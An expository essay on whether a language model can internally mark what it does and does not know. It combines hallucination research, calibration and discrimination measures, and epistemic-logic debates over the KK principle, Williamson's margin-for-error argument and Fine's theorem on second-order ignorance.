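# Whether a predictive model can represent the boundary of its own knowledge

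## What it means to know what one does not know

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by continuing it, and the answer can be just as fluent when the fact never appeared in the training text as when it appeared a thousand times. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it can answer correctly and reliably from those it cannot. Machine learning researchers want to know whether anything inside a model marks this boundary, since a model that had such a marker could decline to answer instead of making something up. Philosophers have argued for much longer over whether people can always tell what they know from what they don't.

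Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the text that models learn from, while a less famous person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

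If a model guesses "3 July" as an obscure person's birthday, the answer looks just like "14 March", which is Einstein's birthday. To tell the two cases apart, the model would need an internal state that differs between them and also tracks whether its answers are right across many other questions. That state would have to affect something, such as whether the model answers at all. What the state represents would also matter, because a state representing "obscure person" and one representing "fact this model has not learned" would occur on many of the same questions.

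### How a model comes by its answers

Models learn mainly through *next-token training*. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Given the start of a passage, the model puts a probability on every token that might follow, and training adjusts the model so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the penalty for the token, and the average penalty over the text is the *loss*, which the field also calls cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

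loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A probability of 0.5 on "chocolate" costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a probability of 1 costs nothing.

The loss formula has no term for truth or for what the model has learned, so it reflects uncertainty indirectly. Suppose a new text gives the birthday of somebody absent from all the training data, and treat the date as a single token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that gives one date 99% and splits the rest evenly among the others has a loss of about 10.5 whenever that date is wrong, which is nearly always. The even spread therefore has the lower average loss. But a chatbot has to print something, and when it draws one date from an even spread, the reader sees the date but not the probabilities.

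A model that has had only this training, on a large body of text, is a *base model*. *Post-training*, which uses chosen examples or rewards, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers often use it to reduce hallucinations, which are confident and plausible falsehoods, and sometimes to teach *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. According to Raschka, the model gets its knowledge from the first stage, and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If a grasp of the boundary of one's own knowledge is part of that intelligence, base models should already have it; otherwise, post-training has to add it.

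### Known, weakly known and unknown facts

Testing whether a model represents the boundary of its knowledge requires first finding that boundary. The usual method is to ask the same question many times and count the right answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used the working definition that a model knows the answer to a question is *a* if it generates *a* in reply. Since replies vary, they gave a base model each question under ten different prompts. For each prompt, the model produced one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and sixteen answers with some randomness in the choice of tokens.

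"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" sorts facts into four grades by how reliably a model answers questions about them. The model was asked each question several times with different example questions in the prompt, both greedily (taking the most likely token at each step) and with random sampling. When asked who founded Science of Mind, its greedy answer was always the correct Ernest Holmes. For the capital of Toledo District, its greedy answer was sometimes the correct Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. For Scott McGrew's occupation, the greedy answers were all wrong (film director, actor), but the sampled ones included the correct "journalist". For the location of Benedict, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts in the dataset were in this last grade, unknown.

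Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used a simpler scheme to survey about 790,000 facts. They drew eight answers to each question and classed a fact as *known* if at least six were right, *weakly known* if two to five were, and *unknown* otherwise. One right answer in eight therefore leaves a fact unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues took any right answer to show that the model had some association with the fact. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh answers from one model for about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weakly known ones did. The boundary is better thought of as a range of weakly known facts between two fairly stable groups than as a line.

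Such labels mean little when guessing is easy. Someone who answers eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get six or more right about 14% of the time, and will then usually earn the label "weakly known". This risk is negligible for questions about birthdays. Habits that happen to produce right answers are a subtler problem. A model that answers "Portuguese" whenever it is asked for the native language of a person with a Brazilian name will earn "known" for people who appear nowhere in its training text. The labels record whether a model reliably gives right answers, and philosophers usually require more than that for knowledge. The researcher also needs an answer key to draw the boundary. The model doesn't have that key, so any marker inside it has to track correctness in some other way.

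### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right. Researchers can compute a language model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal states. These measures can disagree.

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of confidence that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days that a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a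 randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and each get five right.

| Model | Confidence on the five right answers | Confidence on the five wrong answers | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all | 50% on all | perfect | 0.5 |
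| B | 99% on all | 90% on all | poor | 1 |
| C | 80% on four, 20% on one | 20% on four, 80% on one | perfect | 0.8 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 50% and half of its answers are right, but its confidence does not separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Model B is badly overconfident, because all of its 90% answers are wrong. But its 99% answers are all right, so a user who accepted only answers above 95% would never be misled. Anyone with an answer key could fix B's calibration by changing 99% to 100% and 90% to 0%, but no such change can help A, because it gives every answer the same number. Model C is calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, which is closer to what one could hope for in practice. Marking a boundary therefore first requires discrimination, which means giving different confidence to right and wrong answers.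 Calibration becomes important when someone has to decide how much to risk on an answer.

A high AUC does not establish what the score measures. If five of the ten questions were about Einstein and five were about little-known academics, someone who had never seen the model could also reach an AUC of 1 by ranking the questions by how famous their subjects are.

### Knowing that one knows

Philosophers use an operator, K, to write "the agent knows that *p*" as K*p*. Almost everyone accepts that K*p* implies *p*, meaning that nobody can know a falsehood. An agent is *ignorant whether p* when it knows neither *p* nor not-*p*.

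The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes Zoe, who has sharp hearing but cannot see her yard. The yard has a hen, which always clucks, and no dog. A dog there would never bark, so she could not hear one. Her hearing therefore rules out every situation without a hen and leaves two open, one with a dog and one without. Zoe knows whatever is true in all the situations that her information leaves open, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. The same rule applies to facts about her own knowledge. In both open situations she knows about the hen and does not know about the dog, so she knows that she has the first piece of knowledge and lacks the second.

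Zoe thus satisfies two principles that are much less secure than the rule that knowledge implies truth. According to the *KK principle*, if one knows that *p*, then one knows that one knows it (K*p* → KK*p*). A woman who knows that her passport is in the drawer can usually say, if asked, that she knows this and is not guessing. *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also sets out a more cautious version, which requires only that she be *in a position* to know that she knows, even if she never considers the matter. *Negative introspection* is the counterpart for ignorance: if one does not know that *p*, then one knows that one does not know it (¬K*p* → K¬K*p*). A man who draws a blank on the capital of Burkina Faso knows that he does not know it.

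Both principles hold for Zoe because of how the logicians built her case. They assumed that "cannot tell apart" sorts situations into separate groups, and they listed every relevant proposition beforehand. The model cannot represent an agent who has no thought of dogs at all, a condition called *unawareness*. Negative introspection can also fail because of ordinary error. A shopper believes that the bakery closes at six, but it now closes at five. He does not know that it closes at six, because that is false, and he does not realize that he lacks this knowledge.

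DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays resemble the mistake of the shopper, who is unaware of his own ignorance. They equally resemble the answers of a student who knows he is guessing but writes something down anyway in the hope of a mark. The dates alone can't show which comparison is right, and the remedies differ because the student already has the information about his ignorance that the shopper lacks.

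### What "represent" can mean

Agolli (2026) draws a useful distinction in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, as part of an argument that an agent may do well to keep some conclusions its own self-assessment rejects. A system *contains* a piece of information if someone who examined its internal states could in principle recover it. The system *uses* the information if it affects which conclusions the system reaches and which it keeps when challenged. The information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified.

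A system can contain information without using it, as a tree's rings record its age but the tree does nothing with that record. Language models also seem to contain information about their own accuracy that they do not fully report. Agolli cites an experiment by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which a probe of one model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.74 for the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true. The probe had a slight advantage because it had trained on answers already marked right or wrong, but the result suggests that the verdict leaves out something the internal states contain. It is harder to establish that a model uses such information. Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the probability a model gives its answer predicts whether it will abandon that answer on contrary advice. The probability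 could predict this behaviour without causing it, so a stronger test is to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

To say that a model *represents* the boundary of its knowledge can mean that it contains a mark of its ignorance, that the mark affects its answers, or that it can report its ignorance accurately. A model might contain a clear mark of ignorance about Kalai's birthday and still print "3 July". It might instead abstain because of the mark, yet give an unrelated percentage when a user asks how confident it is. The philosophers' phrase "in a position to know" falls between containing the mark and having it available, which is one reason arguments about K need some care when applied to machines.

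Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that a belief must also be true in cases too similar to tell apart from the actual one. He concludes that one can know something without being in a position to know that one knows it. A proof in epistemic logic assumes the KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and shows that nobody can know of their own *second-order ignorance*, which is not knowing whether one is ignorant about a matter. A statistical view holds that prediction alone produces calibrated confidence, because a model lowers its loss by matching its probabilities to frequencies. Others maintain that this confidence doesn't affect behaviour until further training teaches the model to act on it. Critics of scoring argue that no score on predictions can distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove,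 from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing predicted and would remain. The most deflationary view is that a model's apparent self-knowledge is an estimate of how hard the question would be for anyone.

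## The argument that one can know without knowing that one knows

The modern defence of the KK principle comes from Jaakko Hintikka, who built one of the first formal logics of knowledge in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). His original argument is hard to follow, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it using a clarification he published in 1970. Evidence for *p* is *conclusive* if no further inquiry could give someone who has it a reason to stop believing *p*. Suppose a historian has evidence that a letter is genuine, but the evidence does not rule out the possibility that she does not know this. Further inquiry could then, in principle, show her that she does not know it. Since people should not believe what they do not know, this would give her a reason to stop believing that the letter is genuine, so her evidence was not conclusive. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence,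 then anyone who knows something has evidence that also lets them know that they know it.

Hintikka claimed KK only for a strong, idealised concept of knowledge. He thought many philosophers had used this concept, but he distrusted it because it requires evidence that makes further inquiry pointless, which ends discussion. Everyday knowledge requires less. A small child can know that the dog is in the garden without having the concept of knowledge. For the everyday concept, the dispute over KK tends to follow a disagreement about what turns a true belief into knowledge. *Internalists* hold that a person can find out by introspection and reflection whether a belief meets this further condition, which makes KK natural for them. *Externalists* hold that the condition may be something the person cannot check this way, such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

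*Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) describes an old example that favours the externalists. An examinee thinks he is guessing the answers to questions on English history, but his answers are right and come from lessons he has completely forgotten. An externalist will say that he knows the history without knowing that he knows it. An internalist can reply that he does not know it, and neither is likely to persuade the other. Williamson's argument against KK avoids this standoff by starting from the limits of eyesight, which both sides accept.

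### Mr Magoo and the tree

Williamson makes the argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In his example, the short-sighted Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree and has no other information about its height. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is neither 60 nor 6,000 inches, but he cannot judge its height to the nearest inch.

The crucial premise concerns this limit. If the tree were 51 inches tall, Magoo could not tell by looking that it was not 50, since an inch makes no difference that he can see. It follows that if he does know that the tree is not 50 inches tall, then it is not 51 inches tall either. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring heights. Magoo has thought about how far his eyesight can err, so he knows all this. Williamson also assumes *closure*, the principle that Magoo knows whatever follows logically from what he knows. Sharon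 and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, lay out the reasoning that KK then makes available:

1. Magoo knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
2. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if he knows the tree is not 3 inches tall, then it is not 4 inches tall.
4. By closure, he knows that the tree is not 4 inches tall.

Magoo can now repeat this reasoning with 4 in place of 3. After 663 rounds, the premises imply that he knows the tree is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one premise is wrong.

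Giving up the starting point would mean that Magoo cannot see that a tree of more than fifty feet is taller than a teacup. Closure is an idealisation, because no one draws every consequence of what they know, and a tired Magoo might stop after ten rounds of reasoning. But KK would then be safe only as long as Magoo failed to think things through, and as Williamson puts it, "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". That leaves either KK or the premise about eyesight to reject, and Williamson thinks KK is less plausible.

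Williamson supports the premise about eyesight with a general requirement called *safety*: someone knows that *p* only if their belief that *p* would also be true in every sufficiently similar case. Neta and Rohrbaugh offer a counterexample in which a man drinks a glass of pure water and judges that it is pure. The woman beside him has just won the lottery, and if she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass out of spite. His belief is therefore false in a very similar case, yet he seems to know that he is drinking pure water. Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that Williamson's reasoning also fails when the quantity is the same in all the similar cases. If the tree could not easily have had another height, there is no similar case in which it is an inch taller, so safety imposes no margin.

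These are good objections to deriving every margin from safety, but they weaken the argument about Magoo less. His margin is plausible without any general theory, because telling by looking that a 51-inch tree is not 50 inches tall would take much better eyesight than he has.

### The argument on a scale of numbers

A small model keeps the limit on what Magoo can tell apart but leaves out his chain of reasoning. Let the possible situations, or *worlds*, be the whole numbers on a scale. The subject can tell two numbers apart exactly when they differ by more than one. He knows a proposition if it is true in every world that he cannot tell from his own.

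| True value | Values he cannot exclude | He knows it is at least | He knows that he knows it is at least | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the true value is 5 and the subject cannot exclude 4, 5 or 6. He knows that the value is at least 4. But for all he knows the value is 4, and if it were, he would know only that it was at least 3. So he does not know that he knows the value is at least 4, only that he knows it is at least 3. Each further "he knows that" lowers the bound by one. In general, if the true value is *v* and the margin is *m*, the strongest claim that can follow *n* repetitions of "he knows that" is "the value is at least *v* − *nm*".

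KK fails here because the relation between situations the subject cannot tell apart is *non-transitive*. The subject cannot tell 5 from 4 or 4 from 3, but can tell 5 from 3. Zoe, listening for her hen, satisfied KK because her situations fell into separate groups. Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, proves that KK holds throughout a model of this kind exactly when the relation is transitive. His everyday example of a non-transitive relation is a long line of people arranged by height and seen from a distance, in which any two neighbours look equally tall but the first person is obviously taller than the last. The cautious version of KK, which requires only that one be in a position to know that one knows, also fails, because no amount of thought would let the subject tell 5 from 4. Kit Fine's theorem about unknowable ignorance does not apply to such a subject, because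 its proof assumes KK.

### Knowing when one almost certainly does not know

Williamson also argues that a person who knows something may have almost no evidence that they know it. He equates a person's evidence with everything they know, and he starts by giving every world the same probability. In the model above, when the true value is 5, the subject's evidence leaves 4, 5 and 6 open, each with probability one third. The subject knows that the value is from 4 to 6. But he would know this only if the value were exactly 5, because at 4 he could not exclude 3, and at 6 he could not exclude 7. So, given his evidence, the probability that he knows it is one third.

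A finer scale makes the probability much smaller. Williamson imagines an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point to any of a large number of evenly spaced positions. An observer can narrow the position down to within *h* steps on either side of the true one, so the most she knows is that the hand is somewhere in the range of 2*h* + 1 positions. By the same reasoning as before, she would know this only if the hand were at the midpoint of the range, so the probability on her evidence that she knows it is 1/(2*h* + 1). Suppose the positions are one second apart on the dial and her margin is five minutes, so that *h* is 300. When the hand points to 4:00, she knows that it points somewhere between 3:55 and 4:05. The probability on her evidence that she knows this is 1 in 601, and she can know that the probability is this low.

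The result depends on how precise the proposition is. If the range is twice as wide, from 3:50 to 4:10, the probability that the observer knows the hand is within it is 1, because she would know this wherever the hand might be for all she knows. The result also depends on the assumption that she knows exactly how good her eyesight is. If she is unsure about her margin, she has to allow for worlds where her eyesight is a little sharper than it really is, and in some of them she would know "3:55 to 4:05" even with the hand slightly off 4:00. Williamson calculates that if her margin is as likely to be larger than its true value as smaller, the probability that she knows is still at most about one half. It may be far lower, but the model no longer guarantees that.

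### Separating what one sees from what one works out

Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré answered Williamson in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (2007), and Égré's *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* (2006) develops the reply. They distinguish *perceptual* knowledge, which Magoo gets by looking, from *reflective* knowledge, which he has about his own states and abilities. Someone who sees that it is raining may also know that they know it, but not by seeing it. The premise about eyesight should therefore involve both kinds: by reflecting on his eyesight, Magoo knows that if he can *see* that a tree is not *i* inches tall, it is not *i* + 1 inches tall either. KK should likewise be the principle that if he knows something by looking, he is in a position to know by reflection that he does. When Magoo sees that the tree is not 3 inches tall, he can still work out that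 it is not 4. But he has not learned this by looking, so he cannot use the premise again to infer that it is not 5.

Sharon and Spectre reach the same conclusion and give a further reason for restricting the premise. If Magoo measured a 101-inch tree with a tape, he would know that it was not 100 inches tall, so the unrestricted premise would be false. They also consider a broader premise that covers whatever Magoo knows by looking or by reflecting on what he knows by looking. This broader premise would restore the contradiction, but they find it contrived, because bad eyesight is a reason to expect a margin for error in what Magoo sees but not in what he deduces.

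Williamson can reply that introspection is inexact as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a person who feels cold at dawn, warms up slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends to her feelings all morning but notices no change from one millisecond to the next. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. If she always knew when she felt cold, then feeling cold at one moment would guarantee feeling cold at the next, and she would still feel cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at some moment she must feel cold without knowing it.

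Égré accepts this about sensations but not about knowledge. The woman may need to feel cold with some intensity before she knows it, but once she judges "I feel cold", the same judgement supports her knowing that she knows. He agrees with the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that whether the parts of a mind are tuned to each other in this way is partly an empirical question. He thinks knowledge and knowledge of knowledge are more likely to match than sensation and knowledge are.

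The reply blocks the contradiction but has an implausible consequence in the numerical model. Let the true value again be 5, and suppose that looking excludes every value more than one unit away. The subject knows by looking that the value is not 3 or 7. On Dokic and Égré's version of KK, he can know by reflection that he knows this. He also knows that his eyes never exclude a value right next to the true one. So he can exclude 4, which is next to 3, and 6, which is next to 7, and he knows that the value is exactly 5. A man with blurred vision could thus take perfect measurements by noting which values his vision excludes. Real people cannot do this, probably because they do not know exactly which values their eyes exclude. If so, their reflective knowledge of what they see also has a margin for error, as Williamson says.

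Some logicians welcome part of this conclusion. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, Baltag and van Benthem find the standard margin principle defective. They treat observations as events that change what a person knows, and explain how imprecise observation can lead to more precise knowledge. Michael Cohen, in *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* (2021), similarly argues that margins govern observations and not knowledge in general. Suppose that one look from the window leaves 4, 5 and 6 open, and another from the garden leaves 5, 6 and 7. Together they leave only 5 and 6. This narrower range is a good reason not to attach one fixed margin to everything a person knows, but it does not establish KK, since the person may still be unable to tell exactly which values each look excluded.

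### Information, transparency and symmetry

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK by treating knowledge as a matter of information. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees carries the information that the room is at 20 degrees if, under normal conditions, the reading occurs only at that temperature. The observer of the clock is likewise in some state S, which under normal conditions occurs only when the hand is within a certain range. On their account, this connection is a necessary truth about S, so S carries both the information that the hand is in that range and the information that the observer knows it. Julien Dutant reaches a similar result in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* (2007) by changing the margin requirement. On his alternative, knowledge depends roughly on which values could produce the same appearance, rather than on which values lie close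 to the true one. If a tree looks 5 units tall, and only trees of 4, 5 or 6 units ever look that way, then Magoo knows that it is one of these heights. He would know this whenever the tree looked 5 units tall, so he also knows that he knows it.

Williamson has two objections to the information account. The first is that the defence of KK needs the step from "normally *p*" to "normally, normally *p*", which is unreliable because what counts as normal can change. Soon after it became normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. The second is that the account assumes perfect self-knowledge without explaining it. If being in state S were enough to carry the information that one is in S, people would have exact information about their own blood pressure, but they need a device to measure it. Even a perfect image of the clock face inside the observer's head would only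 give her a second clock to read. This objection applies equally to Dutant's proposal, which needs Magoo to know exactly how tall the tree looks to him.

Williamson strengthens the objection with a proof about symmetry. He assumes that the observer sees equally well all around the dial, and that if two positions put her in the same state, so do any two positions that are closer together. Suppose two different positions, however close, put her in the same state. By symmetry, so does the next pair round the dial at that distance, and the pair after that. Because being in the same state is transitive, every position would then put her in the same state, and she would learn nothing by looking. The only alternative is that every difference in position, however small, puts her in a different state. Stalnaker's account would then imply that she knows which of these states she is in, however slightly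 they differ.

Williamson uses the same kind of reasoning to show that KK fails in much richer models than the original clock, including some where the observer is unsure how good her eyesight is. Her eyesight can vary around the dial, provided that if she sees best near 12 and 6 in one possible situation, there is another in which she sees correspondingly best near 3 and 9. But the argument need not apply to something that sorts values into separate groups at known cut-offs. Someone who reads "20" on a digital thermometer, and knows that it rounds to the nearest degree, knows that the temperature is between 19.5 and 20.5. If he can read the display without error, Williamson's proof does not rule out his knowing that he knows this.

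Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow defend KK in *Transparency and the KK Principle* (2018) by looking at how people come to believe that they know. Someone who knows that it is raining can move directly from "it is raining" to "I know that it is raining". The second claim cannot be false when it is based on knowledge of the first, and Das and Salow argue that it is therefore knowledge as well.

Williamson replies that Das and Salow judge a belief's reliability by comparing it with other beliefs formed on the same basis. "On the same basis" is a transitive relation, so the symmetry proof applies to it, and beliefs about the clock would either all share one basis or all have different ones. But a fair test should compare the observer's belief with the one she would form if the hand were one degree away, not if it pointed the opposite way. If the test compares beliefs formed on similar bases instead,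 the guarantee no longer holds. In the model with numbers, a subject at 5 who moves from "at least 4" to "I know that it is at least 4" is right. At 4 he may well still believe "at least 4", but he does not know it, so the same move would give him a false belief. Das and Salow's defence works best for someone who stops believing exactly where they stop knowing, which a person with blurred sight is unlikely to do.

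Part of KK's appeal survives these objections, because KK would explain why it is strange to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." In *Fragile Knowledge* (2022), Simon Goldstein offers a weaker principle, *Fragility*: if someone knows that they do not know that they know *p*, then they do not know *p* (K¬KK*p* → ¬K*p*). This principle allows someone to know *p* without knowing that they know it, provided they do not know that they lack this further knowledge.

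The numerical model shows how much weaker Fragility is than KK. When the true value is 5, the subject knows "at least 4" without knowing that he knows it. Fragility allows this because, for all he knows, the value is 6, and there he would know that he knew it. Fragility rules out the case of "between 4 and 6". At 5 he knows this too, but he can work out that he does not know that he knows it, because there is no value at which he would. Goldstein argues that a theory with margins for error can add Fragility without accepting KK, but it would need a different model for a person's most precise knowledge.

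### What limited discrimination leaves possible

If Williamson is right, KK fails only near the boundary of what someone knows. With a margin of one unit and a true value of 100, the subject could add "he knows that" to "the value is at least 4" up to 96 times and still be right. Magoo can know, and know that he knows, that his 666-inch tree is not 60 inches tall. But he cannot tell exactly where his knowledge ends, because the last cases he knows look to him just like the first ones he does not.

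For a language model, the relevant scale might be how often a fact occurred in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reliably answers questions only about facts that occurred at least 20 times, and that its internal states do not distinguish counts that differ by 5 or less. It would answer correctly about a fact that occurred 22 times, but its internal state would be much like its state for a fact that occurred 18 times. A marker that never labelled an unknown fact as known would have to leave unlabelled every fact that occurred fewer than 25 times, including those that occurred 20 to 24 times, which the model knows.

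The argument applies to a real model only if the model has something that counts as knowledge and its reliability fades gradually across cases that produce nearly the same internal state. Reliable answers are enough for knowledge only on an externalist view. The unstable labels of weakly known facts in the survey by Aijaz and colleagues suggest that reliability does fade gradually in this way. The model does not need to reason like Magoo, since the version with numbers doesn't use his chain of reasoning. It also does not need to know its own margin. The subject in the version with numbers does in effect know his, because it is the same in every world, but KK also fails in Williamson's richer models, where the observer may be unsure of the margin.

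A language model's later computations receive exact numbers from its earlier ones, but this lets the model escape the argument, as the digital thermometer does, only if those numbers exactly separate right answers from wrong ones. Near the boundary, they might not. Questions about Einstein's birthday and Adam Kalai's are far apart on any such scale, so a margin for error would not excuse a model that failed to tell those two cases apart.

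## The argument that some ignorance cannot be known by the one who has it

Williamson's argument is about people who know something without knowing that they know it. It is easier to find people who do not know something and do not realise it, like the shopper with the outdated closing time. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable, because the firm fraudulently hides its losses. The shopper and the investor are both counterexamples to negative introspection, the principle that people always know when they do not know something.

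The principle is controversial largely because it allows so little error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1993 proof by Voorbraak, which adds only the assumptions that people believe whatever they know and that their beliefs are consistent. If the investor wrongly believes he knows the firm is profitable, then by negative introspection he knows that he does not know it. He therefore also believes that he does not know it, which contradicts his first belief. So under negative introspection, nobody with consistent beliefs could mistake a false belief for knowledge. If people also believe that they know whatever they believe, every belief is knowledge.

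Hintikka accepted KK but rejected negative introspection, because information can grow. If a woman knows little now, a situation in which she has learned more is compatible with everything she knows. Once she has learned more, her earlier situation is no longer compatible with what she knows, but negative introspection would require it to be.

In the logic T, knowledge implies truth and people know the consequences of what they know. S4 adds KK to T, and S5 adds negative introspection to S4. Computer scientists and game theorists often use S5 for idealised agents who have a complete overview of their own information, as Zoe had of hers. Hintikka's position is closest to S4, which allows people to be ignorant of their own ignorance.

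### Fine's proof

Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, shows that in the modal logic S4 nobody can know that they have second-order ignorance. Someone is ignorant whether *p* (I*p*) if she knows neither *p* nor not-*p*, and she has second-order ignorance (II*p*) if she is ignorant whether I*p* is true. She has *Rumsfeld ignorance* (I*p* ∧ ¬KI*p*) if she is ignorant whether *p* and does not know that she is. The term is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke in 2002 of "unknown unknowns".

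*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example adapted from earlier work, a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a man had entered the house at night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had got in, the cat would have howled. In either case Watson would have known who or what had come in. The night was silent, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson does not register the silence, so for all he knows there was a man, a dog or no intruder, and he is ignorant of whether a man came in. To know that he is ignorant, he would have to rule out the situation with the man, because in that situation he would know about the man. He cannot rule it out, so he does not know that he is ignorant, which makes him second-order ignorant.

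Fine's proof that Watson cannot know this about himself takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone is not ignorant whether *p* because she knows *p*. By KK, she knows that she knows *p*, so she knows that she is not ignorant whether *p*. The same reasoning applies if she knows not-*p*.
2. Anyone who is not ignorant whether *p* therefore knows that she is not. So anyone who is second-order ignorant whether *p* must also be ignorant whether *p*.
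3. Now suppose that someone knows that she is second-order ignorant whether *p*. By step 2, she can work out that she is ignorant whether *p*, so she knows this too.
4. But what she knows is true, so she really is second-order ignorant, which means that she does not know that she is ignorant whether *p*. This contradicts step 3.

The proof goes back to a well-known 1963 argument by Frederic Fitch that nobody can know a truth of the form "it is raining and I do not know that it is raining". Knowing the whole sentence would require knowing that it is raining, which would make the second half false. Rumsfeld ignorance has the same form, with one's own ignorance in place of the rain. Fine shows that in S4 it is equivalent to second-order ignorance.

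Second-order ignorance also leads to higher orders. Watson cannot know that he is second-order ignorant. He also cannot know that he is not, because that is false. He is therefore ignorant of whether he is second-order ignorant, which is third-order ignorance, and the same reasoning applies at every higher order. So in S4, a person either knows the answer to a question, knows that she does not know it, or is ignorant at every order. *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) describes a similar loop for ignorance of a particular truth, the kind in Fitch's result.

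The theorem excludes only knowledge of one's own second-order ignorance while it lasts. Holmes can know that Watson is second-order ignorant, and can end the condition by mentioning the silence. Watson can then know that he was second-order ignorant a minute earlier. Fine's description of second-order ignorance as "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape" is therefore a little too strong.

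Fine uses a list to show why this is surprising. Suppose a woman could write down everything she knows. If she knew that the list was complete, she could find out what she does not know by looking for what is missing. For example, if neither "a man came in" nor "no man came in" were on the list, she would conclude that she was ignorant on this point. But if she is second-order ignorant whether a man came in, she cannot know that the list is complete, even if it is, because if she knew this, she would see that both sentences were missing and would know of her ignorance.

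The same proof works for belief. Fine notes that the argument needs only consistency, not truth, so "knows" can be read as "believes" throughout, provided that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. Being ignorant of whether *p* then means having no opinion on *p*. This version is useful for systems such as language models, because people dispute whether such systems know anything.

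### Why the proof needs KK

Step 1 uses KK, and the proof fails without it. An example of this failure is the numerical model of inexact eyesight, in which a subject cannot tell neighbouring whole numbers apart. Suppose the question is whether the value is at least 5.

| True value | Values he cannot exclude | Ignorant whether it is at least 5? | Ignorant whether he is ignorant? |
|---|---|---|---|
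| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | no | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | no | yes |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | no | no |

When the value is 6, the subject knows that it is at least 5. But he cannot exclude 5, and if the value were 5, he would not know this. He is therefore second-order ignorant without being ignorant, contrary to step 2 of the proof. When the value is 5, the values he cannot exclude are 4, 5 and 6, and he is second-order ignorant at all three. He therefore knows that he is second-order ignorant, which Fine's theorem rules out for anyone who satisfies KK.

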